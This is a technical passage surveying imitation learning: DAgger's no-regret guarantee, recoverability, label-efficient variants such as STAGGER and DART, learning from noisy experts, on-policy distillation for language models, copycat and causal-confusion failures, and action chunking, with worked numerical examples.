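The analysis of DAgger comes from online learning, where an algorithm chooses a policy in each round before seeing that round's loss function. Its *regret* is the average loss of its choices minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm whose regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an opponent chooses the loss functions.

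Ross and colleagues let each round score policies on the states that the round's own policy visits. If π_i drives in round i, the loss of any policy π in that round is

ℓ_i(π) = average loss of π over d(π_i).

When π is π_i itself, this is the policy's loss on the states it causes, which is what the developer wants to be low. Let ε_N be the average loss over all N rounds of the best single policy in hindsight, and γ_N the regret. By the definition of regret,

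(1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

At least one policy in the sequence is no worse than the average, so its loss on the states it visits is at most ε_N + γ_N. That policy may not be the last one, so DAgger uses validation to choose among them. The guarantee holds even if the policies never converge.

In each round, DAgger picks the policy that would have done best on all the data so far, a strategy called follow-the-leader. This strategy is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), and γ_N then shrinks roughly like 1/N. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so the no-regret property is an assumption for networks.

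The guarantee also depends on ε_N, which measures how well any single policy can fit the collected states. Those states may have come from poor early policies. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which this matters. A route forks at the start and then requires two more decisions. The only available policies are "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left at the fork, then keeps left on the left branch and right on the right branch. A driver who chooses left at the fork ends up on the right branch by accident one time in four.

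"Always left" makes two mistakes when that accident happens and none otherwise, for an average of 0.5 mistakes per run. "Always right" makes one mistake in every run, at the fork. But when "always right" is driving, the expert's labels are left, right, right. Most of them agree with the policy, so retraining returns the same policy each time. Its regret is zero because it is the best policy for the states it visits.

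Learning starts out wrong in this way only if more than three quarters of the initial demonstrations had the accident. The chance of this is one in four with a single demonstration and less than one in a million with 20. Behaviour cloning, which never collects states from "always right", finds the better policy as the number of demonstrations grows.

### Recoverability

A policy can have a low error rate on the states it visits and still have a high cost, because one wrong action may put the vehicle in a ditch. Let u, which measures *recoverability*, be the most that a single wrong action can add to the expected remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. Let e be the policy's error rate on d(learner), whereas ε is its error rate on d(expert).

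Ross and colleagues compare the policy with the expert by handing over the controls one step later each time.

1. For each t from 0 to T, imagine a run in which the policy makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. At t = 0 the expert drives throughout, and at t = T the policy does.
2. The run with t policy decisions and the run with t − 1 have the same state distribution up to step t. They differ only in who acts at step t, and the expert drives from then on in both.
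3. The difference in expected cost between these two runs is therefore at most u times the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step t, in a state that the policy itself has reached.
4. Adding the differences for all T steps gives an excess cost of at most uTe.

Suppose the policy makes one mistake per 500-frame drive on average, so e is 0.002. If the expert can undo any mistake at a total cost of 5, then u is 5 and the expected excess cost is at most 5. If a mistake can leave the vehicle in a ditch for the rest of the drive, u is 500 and the bound is 500, which is no better than assuming the worst. The bound is then quadratic in the length of the drive, like the one for behaviour cloning.

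Recoverability depends on the expert as well as the environment. In the previous section's example of the alternating sequence, an expert who only flips the previous output would stay out of phase after the learner's slip, so u would be about T. The learner could not learn from this expert's labels how to get back in phase. An expert who knows the correct phase would fix the sequence at the next step, and u would be 1. Ross and colleagues also note that u stays bounded, however long the task, if the influence of past states decays geometrically while the expert is in control. Fast mixing, which makes correlated frames more informative, therefore also limits the harm a mistake does.

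### Counting runs instead of frames

In practice, each round estimates the policy's loss from m sampled runs, and the frames within a run are correlated. Runs from different rounds are also dependent, because the policy that drives in round 10 depends on the labels from rounds 1 to 9.

Ross and colleagues handle both kinds of dependence by counting one deviation per run. The deviation Y is the policy's true average loss on its own states minus its average loss over that run's frames. Given everything that happened before the run, Y has mean zero, because the expectation of a sum does not depend on correlation between its terms. Correlation within the run affects only the spread of Y around zero, and Y always lies between -1 and 1 if losses lie between 0 and 1.

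A running total whose next increment always has mean zero, given the past, is a *martingale*. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far a martingale with bounded increments can drift. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average deviation over m runs in each of N rounds is at most

√(2 log(1/δ) / (mN)).

This formula does not depend on the number of frames. With one lap in each of 20 rounds and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is at most √(5.99/20), or 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each lap has 1,000 frames and we wrongly counted all 20,000 as independent, we would get 0.017. We would need about 2,400 laps to bring the valid bound below 0.05.

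The figure of 0.55 comes from counting each lap as a single example, so the true error will usually be smaller. By this argument, making the sampling error negligible over a whole run takes on the order of T² laps, or about six million for T = 1,000. Ross and colleagues expect that strong convexity could reduce the order to about T log T.

### The 2011 experiments

DAgger needed far fewer laps than that in the racing game where extra, nearly identical expert laps had not reduced falls. The policy steered a constant-speed kart five times a second, using a linear function of a small image. Each round added one lap of about 1,000 frames. DAgger's policy had almost stopped falling off the track after five rounds, and it never fell after 15. SMILe's policy still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, partly because it sometimes picked a bad action at random.

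Ross and colleagues also trained a policy to play Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, but the policy saw only a grid of cells around Mario and a short history. The policy trained on the expert's own games often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its games contained no examples of how to get away from one.

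DAgger's later policies learned to free Mario when he got stuck because the expert had labelled the states where earlier policies got stuck. They travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, out of about 4,250. When the expert made some of the decisions in the early rounds, with a probability that halved each round, the average was 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's occasional decisions freed Mario, so more varied frames replaced some of the near-identical ones of him standing at the same obstacle.

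In both games, the policy was too simple to copy the expert or had too little information to do so. Laskey and colleagues compared simpler and more expressive policies in 100 randomly generated grid worlds with a simulated expert. A linear classifier learned better from labels on the states it visited than from demonstrations. With deep decision trees, which could represent the expert's policy, the two methods did about equally well. This fits Song and colleagues' suggestion that DAgger helps most when no policy available to the learner matches the expert's.

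### One label per run

Foster and colleagues prove that interaction brings no general gain when data is counted in whole trajectories and the learner uses the same parameters at every step. Their proof uses a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which a single mistake adds at most 1 to the total loss. After n runs of T steps each, no method can guarantee an excess loss below the order of T/n, even if the expert labels every state the learner visits. Behaviour cloning already achieves this order.

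For example, suppose one drive in 100 takes place entirely in fog, and the wrong headlight setting adds 1 to the loss in every foggy frame. The expert can correct the setting in the next frame, so u is 1. After 100 drives, there is a 37% chance that none was foggy, and in that case the learner can only guess the right setting. This chance is the same whether the expert or the learner drives, because the driver doesn't affect how often fog occurs.

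Interaction helps if each step has its own policy. Foster and colleagues show that a version of DAgger then improves on behaviour cloning by replacing R, the largest possible total cost of a run, with u.

The result changes again if we count labels. In a foggy drive, one labelled frame would teach the learner the right setting, and the other 499 labels would add nothing. Li and Zhang based their algorithm STAGGER (State-wise DAgger) on this idea. In each round, the current policy completes a run, the expert labels one randomly chosen state from it, and the algorithm updates the policy.

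Labelling one random frame per run loses little information if frames within a run resemble each other. It also lets the policy improve sooner, because an expert who labels 500 frames of one run keeps labelling the mistakes of a policy that the first few labels could have improved. According to Li and Zhang, labelling whole trajectories can therefore require a factor of T more labels.

Suppose the expert's policy is one of B deterministic policies. With N labels, the excess cost of STAGGER's policy is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

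uT [log B + 2 log(1/δ)] / N.

To compare this with behaviour cloning, let C be the cost of one such label relative to one frame of an ordinary demonstration. The budget for N labels would pay for CN demonstration frames, or CN/T whole demonstrations. Behaviour cloning's guarantee is then of order RT log B/(CN). Apart from constants, STAGGER has the better guarantee if u is smaller than R/C, or equivalently if

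C < R/u.

Because the comparison ignores constants, C should be well below R/u. For example, with a million candidate policies, 500-frame drives, a cost of up to 1 per frame and δ = 0.05, 2,000 demonstrations limit the expected excess cost to about 4.2, as calculated in the previous section. If u is 10, STAGGER reaches the same limit with about 23,600 labels instead of a million demonstration frames, so it would be cheaper even if each label cost as much as 40 frames. But it would need about 23,600 runs by the learner rather than 2,000 by the expert. Li and Zhang's analysis treats the learner's runs as free, which may be reasonable in a simulator but rarely is on a road.

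Li and Zhang compared STAGGER with behaviour cloning on four simulated robots that have to move forward: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. The experts were deterministic neural networks, and each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. STAGGER did better and was more stable with the same number of labels, though the gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper, the easier tasks. On several tasks it matched or beat behaviour cloning while using half as many labels. The robots' actions are continuous, but the theory covers only discrete actions.

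Distribution shift may not explain all of this advantage. In a later comparison on the same tasks, Li and Zhang used 400 labels for Hopper and Ant and 1,200 for the other two. Behaviour cloning's labels came in order from consecutive demonstrations, so 400 labels covered less than half of a full-length run. STAGGER's 400 labels came from 400 different runs, so its data were much less correlated, as well as coming from its own state distribution. Training a third policy on one random frame from each of 400 expert runs would separate the two effects.

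A vehicle that starts STAGGER with no training may also crash too early to reach the useful states. WARM-STAGGER starts with ordinary demonstrations, keeps only the policies that agree with all of them, and then collects labels as STAGGER does. Li and Zhang give the example of a driver on the edge of a cliff. A wrong move there is fatal, but the driver occasionally slips onto a safe slope, where a wrong move leads to a rest area. The expert never enters the rest area, so demonstrations never show how to leave it. A learner without demonstrations keeps falling off the cliff. Combining demonstrations that cover the edge with a few labels in the rest area solves the problem with much less labeling effort than either source alone.

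On the four robots, with each label costing twice as much as a demonstration frame, WARM-STAGGER outperformed both other methods when it started with a suitable number of demonstrations. Li and Zhang tried an eighth, a quarter and a half of the label budget, but a developer would not know in advance which share was suitable.

### Labelling states that someone else caused

The cost ratio C may be high when the expert is human, because a person labelling a recording has to guess what a movement would have done, while a driver sees the effect of each movement and adjusts the next one.

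Laskey and colleagues tested this with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and, in two rounds of 20, labelled 40 of the robot's own runs. To label a run, they watched it at half speed and indicated with a mouse what the robot should have done. Neural networks trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of trials, compared with about 40% for networks trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled runs.

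Five of the students later labelled recordings of their own demonstrations, trying to match their original movements. Their labels correlated with those movements at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending and retracting the arm. Since the students could not reliably reproduce their own actions even in states they had caused themselves, labels on the robot's states are unlikely to be more accurate.

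The mouse may account for some of the mismatch, as the demonstrations used a different device. The networks trained with labelled runs also had a higher error on held-out data (3.4 mm against 2.1 mm), but part of their test data came from the robot's runs, which contain more varied and awkward positions. The study therefore can't separate the effect of poor labels from that of harder states. Letting the person take over the controls avoids labelling afterwards, but the person's choice of when to intervene affects the data.

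### Disturbing the demonstrator

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) collects recovery examples another way, by adding random noise to the controls while the expert is demonstrating. In the driving example, the motor might turn the wheels a little more or less than the person intended. The vehicle drifts, the person steers back, and the recording includes the correction.

The method trains on the action the person intended rather than the noisy one the vehicle carried out. If the labels contained the noise, the policy would learn to imitate that too.

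The noise should resemble the mistakes that the trained policy will make, but nobody knows those mistakes before training. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) therefore alternates between collecting data and adjusting the noise.

1. Record some demonstrations with the current noise, and fit a policy to all the data so far.
2. Measure how the policy's actions differ from the expert's intended actions on these demonstrations. Let Σ be the average outer product of these errors, which records their size and direction.
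3. Guess the total squared error, α, that the final policy will make over a run of T steps.
4. Use Gaussian noise with covariance Σ × α/(T tr Σ) in the next demonstrations, where tr Σ is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ. This keeps the directions of the policy's errors but scales their size to the guess.

A bound shows why the noise should match the policy's mistakes. If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss over T steps differs between its own runs and the noisy demonstrations by at most T√(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the distribution of the demonstrations covers the policy's runs. D is infinite if the policy does something that never happens in the demonstrations. So if the set of actions is finite and the expert always acts the same way in a given state, a single departure by the policy makes D infinite when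 there is no noise. Noise that covers the departure can make D finite, but the bound is informative only if D is below 2, because the total loss can't exceed T.

The experiments covered simulated walking robots and a real robot that had to grasp an object in clutter. On the hardest simulated task, a humanoid, DART needed as little as a third of DAgger's computing time. The noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the policies that DAgger had to run received 80% less reward than the expert. A physical robot running such policies might damage itself or its surroundings. In the grasping task, four people trained the robot, and it performed 62% better on average with DART than with behaviour cloning.

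Laskey and colleagues note that noise offers no improvement if the policy can represent the expert perfectly and is trained on enough data. Their analysis also assumes that the noise does not change how the expert behaves. A driver who feels that the steering is unreliable may slow down or grip the wheel harder, and the demonstrations would then show more cautious driving.

### Experts who make mistakes

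In DART, the computer adds the noise, so it can be separated from the expert's intended action. If the noise comes from the expert, the recording contains only the noisy action. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who, with probability η at each step, takes a random action instead of the intended one. The paper compares the learned policy with the expert's intended actions, not the noisy ones.

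The data needed to learn from demonstrations alone can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose a random action sends the vehicle down a side road from which it cannot return. The expert is still on the intended route at step t only if none of the earlier actions was random, which has probability (1 − η)^t. With η = 0.05, about one demonstration in 140 billion stays on the route for 500 steps. A policy that has learned the expert's intended actions makes no random moves, so it would reach the late part of the route in every run, even though the demonstrations almost never cover that part.

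If the learner drives and the expert only labels, the learner can reach those states itself. A random label then adds noise to the training data without moving the vehicle, and further labels average the noise out. Sriraman and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the number of labelled runs does not depend on the length of the task, provided the expert's intended actions are deterministic and the noise is spread thinly over many actions.

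The table shows roughly how many times more trajectories their guarantees require than with a noise-free expert, for T = 500 and ignoring constants.

| Probability of a random action, η | Demonstrations only, (1 − η)^−(T+2) | Labels on the learner's runs, (1 − η)^−2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.7 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 155 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 150 billion | 1.11 |

The middle column describes the worst case. Sriraman and colleagues construct a three-action problem showing that the exponential growth is unavoidable in general. The growth becomes serious once the expert makes more than about one random move per run. If experts can return to the route after a slip, their demonstrations will also cover the late states, and the penalty is probably much smaller. The penalty also doesn't apply if the learner only aims to match the noisy expert.

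The expert's intentions must also be identifiable. If the noise favours one wrong action strongly enough, the learner cannot tell which action the expert intended, however many labels it collects. The result in the last column assumes an upper limit on η and on how much probability the noise gives to any single action. When the intended actions are random, the best guarantee for the main algorithm requires the learner to know the noise exactly, and the number of runs grows like T², which is still far slower than exponential growth. The finding is consistent with the result that interaction brings no general gain per trajectory, because that result concerns experts without such noise.

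### Language models that learn from a teacher model

For language models, the expert is often a larger model, so human fatigue doesn't limit the labelling. In *on-policy distillation*, the student model writes an answer, the teacher model computes its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The text so far is the state and the next token is the action, so, as in DAgger, the expert labels the states that the learner visits. The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning on answers that the teacher wrote, which is behaviour cloning.

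Sriraman and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy methods on school mathematics problems, using a teacher of about a billion parameters and a student of 270 million. They made the teacher noisy by raising its *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent. At the normal temperature, the teacher solved 60% of the test problems, and all the on-policy methods clearly beat supervised fine-tuning. At the high temperature, the teacher solved none, and both supervised fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation failed completely, even though on-policy distillation trains on the student's own text.

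Only a variant of a new method, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), made progress. In NAIL, the student always writes its most likely token, whereas in standard distillation it picks tokens at random according to its probabilities. A student that has copied the noisy teacher's probabilities and picks tokens this way makes the same random mistakes as the teacher, so its texts go wrong in the same way. Always writing the most likely token avoids these mistakes. Raising the temperature does not change which token has the highest probability, so the teacher's probabilities still contain the information that its answers lack.

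The same difference appeared in a task where the student had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, with the intermediate results written out. The teacher made an error with probability 0.2 at each token and wrote only random tokens after its first error. Two variants of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while the other methods learned nothing after more than a million interactions with the teacher. With a noise-free teacher, supervised fine-tuning learned fastest. On-policy data was therefore not enough by itself in these experiments, because how the student chose its actions also mattered.

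Agents for long computer tasks commonly learn from complete teacher trajectories. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter command-line agent on the first part of each teacher trajectory. Lengthening that part from about 4,000 to 12,000 tokens raised the number of successful attempts from 78 to 111, but lengthening it to 16,000 produced 110. They attribute this plateau to the late stages of a task, where situations vary more and the data contain too few examples of them.

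Adding only the later parts to which a student trained on the early parts assigned the highest probability raised the number of successful attempts to 126. This selection may bring the training data closer to what the student would do itself. But the student still learns only from histories that the teacher produced, which don't include the consequences of the student's own mistakes.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had the student start each task, which was to find and fix a software bug, and had the teacher take over at a random point within the first 30 turns. The teacher saw the history but was not told that another model had produced it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it, and the teacher then found and fixed it. The student trained only on the teacher's turns,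 so it did not learn to repeat its own mistakes.

The idea resembles AggreVaTe, an older extension of DAgger. According to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), the student begins a trajectory in AggreVaTe and the teacher completes it. A program can test the result when the teacher completes the task, but not when the teacher only labels a single turn. Lauffer and colleagues kept only the runs in which the final code passed all the tests.

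On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, students trained this way solved more tasks than students trained on complete teacher trajectories. The relative gain was 14% for students with seven billion parameters and 13% for those with 32 billion, and the larger student trained this way solved 40.0% of the tasks. Lauffer and colleagues also tested an existing 32-billion-parameter model trained only on teacher trajectories. They found that it solved 36.4%, but its developers reported 40.2%. Differences in test set-up can therefore be almost as large as the gain from the method, so only comparisons within one set-up are reliable.

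The method does not inherit DAgger's guarantee, as Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge. Only the history up to the takeover comes from the student, and the states after it depend on the teacher's actions. Some tasks take up to 80 turns, so a takeover within the first 30 never shows how to recover from a mistake the student makes later. Keeping only successful runs narrows the data further, because it removes every case in which the teacher could not repair the student's early mistakes.

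## Policies that learn to repeat the previous action

Giving a driving policy more information can make it drive worse. A single camera image doesn't show how fast the other cars are moving, so developers often add recent frames, the vehicle's speed or the last action to the input. But people drive smoothly, so if the input reveals the last action, a policy can usually predict the driver's next action by repeating the last one.

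Suppose a driver uses only the brake and the throttle, and switches between them at 12 frames of a 600-frame drive. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the driver in 588 frames, or 98%. A policy that judges the road in every frame and is right 97% of the time would score lower on held-out drives. But when the copying policy drives, it never switches, so if it starts with the brake on, it brakes for the whole run.

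### Why independent frames would not help

This shortcut depends on a correlation within each row of the table, between the previous action, which the input reveals, and the next action, which is the label. If we took one random frame from each of a million such drives, the rows would be i.i.d., but the previous action would still equal the label in 98% of them. Shuffling the rows doesn't remove the correlation either, because it leaves each row unchanged.

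Using an older frame weakens the shortcut. If the input reveals only the action from ten frames ago, copying is wrong for ten frames after every change. With 12 well-separated changes in 600 frames, copying is still right in 480 of them, or 80%.

Copying the previous action still predicts the expert's actions well on held-out demonstrations, because the expert chose that previous action by looking at the road. When the policy drives, the previous action is its own, as in the earlier example of the car at a yellow light. Smooth demonstrations encourage copying, but the resulting failures come from learner-caused distribution shift.

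### Causal confusion, copying and inertia

Researchers use three names for failures of this kind, and the names are not interchangeable.

*Causal confusion*, the broadest term, means that a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that receives images of the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on.

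They tested the idea on MountainCar (a simulated car that has to climb a hill), a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. For each task they trained two policies with the same network design on the same demonstrations, but also gave one of them the previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a number on the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the number had a lower held-out loss but also a lower score.

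de Haan and colleagues also cite a 2019 driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that did not. On the road, it needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30 on average) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38), though both measures varied widely.

The *copycat problem* is a form of causal confusion in which the policy infers the previous action from recent frames and is misled by it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied it on six simulated robots. They removed velocities from the input and gave the policy two successive frames. To detect copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The network's squared error was lower for the cloned policy's actions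 than for the expert's on all six robots, by a factor of about 8 on Hopper and 38 on Humanoid.

Cloning can also make actions more predictable by averaging out noise in the expert's actions, so this test alone does not prove copying. But the clones whose actions had become most predictable relative to the expert's also tended to get the lowest rewards relative to the expert's. Some failures also looked like copying. A walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended, and some HalfCheetah policies never moved from rest.

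One symptom in driving policies is *inertia*, where the car stops and does not start again. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found it in policies whose input was one image, the car's speed and a navigation command, with no past frames. In their recordings, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary, so a low speed predicted no throttle.

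Codevilla and colleagues counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving, and the share of these failures rose with the amount of data. The extra hours of ordinary driving mostly repeated the same pattern.

A policy that stays still is not necessarily copying its previous action. The robot arms that never left their rest pose in Cowling's experiments may have failed to start because the demonstrators usually stayed still in that pose.

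### Hiding the previous action

The simplest remedy is to give the policy only the current frame. This can fail if the frame lacks information needed to choose an action, such as velocities, or if it reveals the previous action, as a visible brake light does. On HalfCheetah, Wen and colleagues found that a policy with one frame scored −38 and a policy with two frames scored 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert. The second frame therefore improved performance there, even if it also encouraged copying.

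Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the network to predict the speed from the image. They hoped this would make the policy rely more on visual cues, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light. In an unfamiliar town and weather, it raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. These rates reflect every kind of failure, not only failure to restart, and some cars still failed to restart.

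Another approach is to test which inputs to hide. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then ran it with different subsets hidden and compared the rewards. On MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the misleading input within tens of runs. The 30 inputs they used for Pong have about a billion subsets, too many to test individually, so the search relies on each input contributing separately to the score. Each input must also describe only one thing, because hiding a number that mixes the previous action with the car's position would remove both.

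Developers can't always run the policy to collect rewards. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose which inputs to hide without using rewards or asking the expert, but their method requires the developer to be able to set the state in which a run starts.

Wen and colleagues remove information about the previous action from the network's internal representation. An encoder condenses the recent frames into a short list of numbers, e_t, which the rest of the policy uses to choose the action a_t. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from e_t, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction inaccurate.

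Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, because the previous action and the correct next action are usually the same. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, and the encoder tries to maximise

H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t),

the uncertainty that remains about the previous action once e_t and a_t are known. During a steady stretch, a_t already gives the previous action away, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding it. What the encoder has to hide is mainly whether the action has just changed.

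On Hopper, the adversary increased the held-out error in predicting the expert's next action about tenfold, but it also raised the average reward from 293 to 683. Adding noise to e_t and penalising the information it carries raised the reward further, to 1,086, while the expert scored 1,780. On Humanoid, the full method scored only 671, while the expert scored 4,963. DAgger, which trains on states where the previous action is the policy's own, did much better on the walking robot after 1,000 expert labels (2,170 against 1,296).

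The adversarial method assumes that the developer knows which input is misleading and that the expert does not need the information the method removes. If drivers wait for a second before pulling away, the encoder may discard the information the policy needs to time the wait. Wen and colleagues also report that the improvement was not yet significant with image inputs.

### Giving more weight to changes

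A developer can also discourage copying by giving more weight to the frames where the action changes. In the 600-frame drive, a weight of 49 on each of the 12 changes gives them the same total weight as the other 588 frames, so copying has a weighted error rate of 50%.

If the input always shows when a change is due, weighting leaves the best policy as it was. Otherwise, it makes the policy change too often. If the expert changes action with probability q in some state, a weight of w turns that probability into

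wq / (1 − q + wq).

Suppose a driver always pulls away in the fifteenth frame after a light turns green, and the input shows that the light is green but not how long it has been green. The driver therefore presses the throttle in one of every 15 of these frames. With w = 49, the policy learns to press it with probability 49/63, or 78%, so a policy that samples its actions pulls away after 1.3 frames on average.

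Without the weights, the policy learns the correct probability of pulling away in each frame, 1/15, but it still does not reproduce the pause. It pulls away within five frames 29% of the time and is still waiting after 30 frames 13% of the time. If it always takes the most likely action, it never pulls away.

These weights also make 600 independent frames only as informative as about 47 equally weighted ones, by the formula used earlier for drives of unequal length. The policy also learns more from a driver's momentary slips, because they count as changes. It is safer to use the changes for evaluation, by reporting the held-out error on them separately. The copying policy is wrong in only 2% of all frames, but in all 12 of the frames where the action changes.

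### Predicting several actions at once

With *action chunking*, a policy predicts the next k actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before it uses a new observation. Carrying out actions without new observations is called *open-loop execution*. Two robot-learning methods from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, popularized action chunking, and nearly all large robot policies now use it.

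Copying the previous action is less accurate when a policy predicts actions in chunks. If a policy in the 600-frame drive had to predict ten actions at a time and filled each chunk with the previous action, about 11% of its predictions would be wrong instead of 2%. Most chunking policies also receive only one or two frames, so they have little history for working out the previous action. But neither point explains why the robot should carry out several predicted actions before observing again.

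The usual explanations for why action chunking helps are that chunks keep the robot's movements consistent, that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound, and that predicting several actions teaches the network better features. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations with *delayed policies*. A delayed policy makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It therefore neither commits to a sequence of actions nor reduces the number of decisions.

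A delayed policy can reproduce the driver's pause exactly. If it acts on the image from 14 frames ago, it waits while the light in that image is red and pulls away once it is green. But it would also react 14 frames late to a child running into the road.

Lazzati and colleagues trained Diffusion Policies to predict 20 actions from human demonstrations of simulated robot tasks. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, an observation from about ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current observation did. If people acted only on the current observation, it should predict their actions at least as well as an earlier one. Part of the reason is that people pause. In one task, the demonstrators stopped for several steps after reaching a drawer handle, and the policy that used the current observation had much higher error there than the one that used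 an earlier observation.

The table gives success rates in per cent, with the best chunk length or delay for each task. In the last column, the policy picks a random delay at every step.

| Task | One action from the current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
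| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On the LIBERO tasks, a fixed delay did about as well as chunks or better, so consistent movement and fewer decisions were not essential there. On the other three tasks, a fixed delay recovered only part of the gain from chunks, while random delays came close to chunks. Random delays also matched chunks in three tasks on a real robot arm.

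Lazzati and colleagues explain the remaining gain as *implicit ensembling*. A chunking policy learns to predict the same action from observations at many different delays, so it resembles an ensemble of separate predictors, which often generalises better than one predictor. The evidence for this is mixed. Averaging the predictions from different delays reduced the prediction error, as expected of an ensemble, but the averaged policy succeeded in only 42.2% of Tool Hang runs. Training several chunking policies separately and combining them, however, raised success on that task to 87.6%.

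### Why an old observation can reduce compounding error

Copying human pauses explains only part of the benefit of chunking. Across the LIBERO-90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little relation between how much chunking helped and how much better an old observation predicted the human's action. They therefore also analysed compounding error in an environment without randomness.

Let d be the distance between the learner's state and the expert's. Assume that the distance at the next step is at most d plus the difference between their actions. Assume also that the policy's actions in any two states differ by no more than the states do, and that the policy's error on the expert's states is at most ε.

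1. If the policy acts on the current state, its action differs from the expert's by at most d + ε. The next distance is then at most d + (d + ε) = 2d + ε, so the distance can double at every step.
2. If the policy predicts k actions from one state, each of them differs from the expert's by at most d + ε, where d is the distance when the chunk began. After k steps the distance is at most d + k(d + ε), so it grows by a factor of about k + 1 per chunk.
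3. Over H steps, the worst-case factor is therefore of order 2^H for single actions and (k + 1)^(H/k) for chunks.

For H = 100, the factor is about 10^30 for single actions, 26 billion for k = 10 and 2,601 for k = 50. Lazzati and colleagues prove that a delay of k steps gives the same bound as chunks of k actions. The delayed policy still makes a decision at every step, but it benefits from using an older state, which has had less time to drift from the expert's.

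The theorem assumes the policy predicts all the actions in a chunk with an error of at most ε, although actions further ahead are usually harder to predict. It also leaves out surprises such as gusts of wind, which a policy acting on an old observation can't correct for in time. The factors describe the worst case and are little help in predicting how fast errors grow on an ordinary robot.

Lazzati and colleagues ran their main experiments at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunked ones, but they improved greatly when each decision covered a block of five actions. People probably update their movements fewer than 50 times per second, so consistency between neighbouring actions may matter more at high frequencies.

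### Longer inputs instead of longer execution

In open-loop execution, a robot takes several actions before observing again, which makes it slow to correct errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots need long open-loop execution mainly because their policies receive too little history. A *Markovian* expert chooses actions using only the information in the policy's input, while a non-Markovian expert also uses earlier events or a private plan, as people do.

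Zeng and colleagues trained policies to predict 15 actions from two frames, and varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before the policy received new frames. On four simulated tasks, policies trained on human demonstrations did best with an intermediate number of actions, while policies trained on demonstrations from Markovian experts did best, or nearly best, with new frames after every action. In a task where the robot screwed a leg into a table top, adding hidden pauses and plans to a scripted Markovian expert made an intermediate number best again.

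Compounding error had a smaller effect on the table-leg task. With 100 demonstrations from the Markovian expert, executing four actions at a time worked best. With 200 or more, the advantage of longer execution largely disappeared. The researchers also added three rounds of 40 expert corrections, each correction starting shortly before the policy failed. This barely changed the best number of actions to execute at a time for policies trained on the non-Markovian expert, probably because the corrections contained the same hidden pauses and plans.

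Longer inputs had a much larger effect. With 200 human demonstrations and 16 or 20 frames of input, the best policies executed one or two actions before taking a new observation. With 1,000 demonstrations from the non-Markovian scripted expert, the best long-input policy executed fewer than four actions between observations and succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy.
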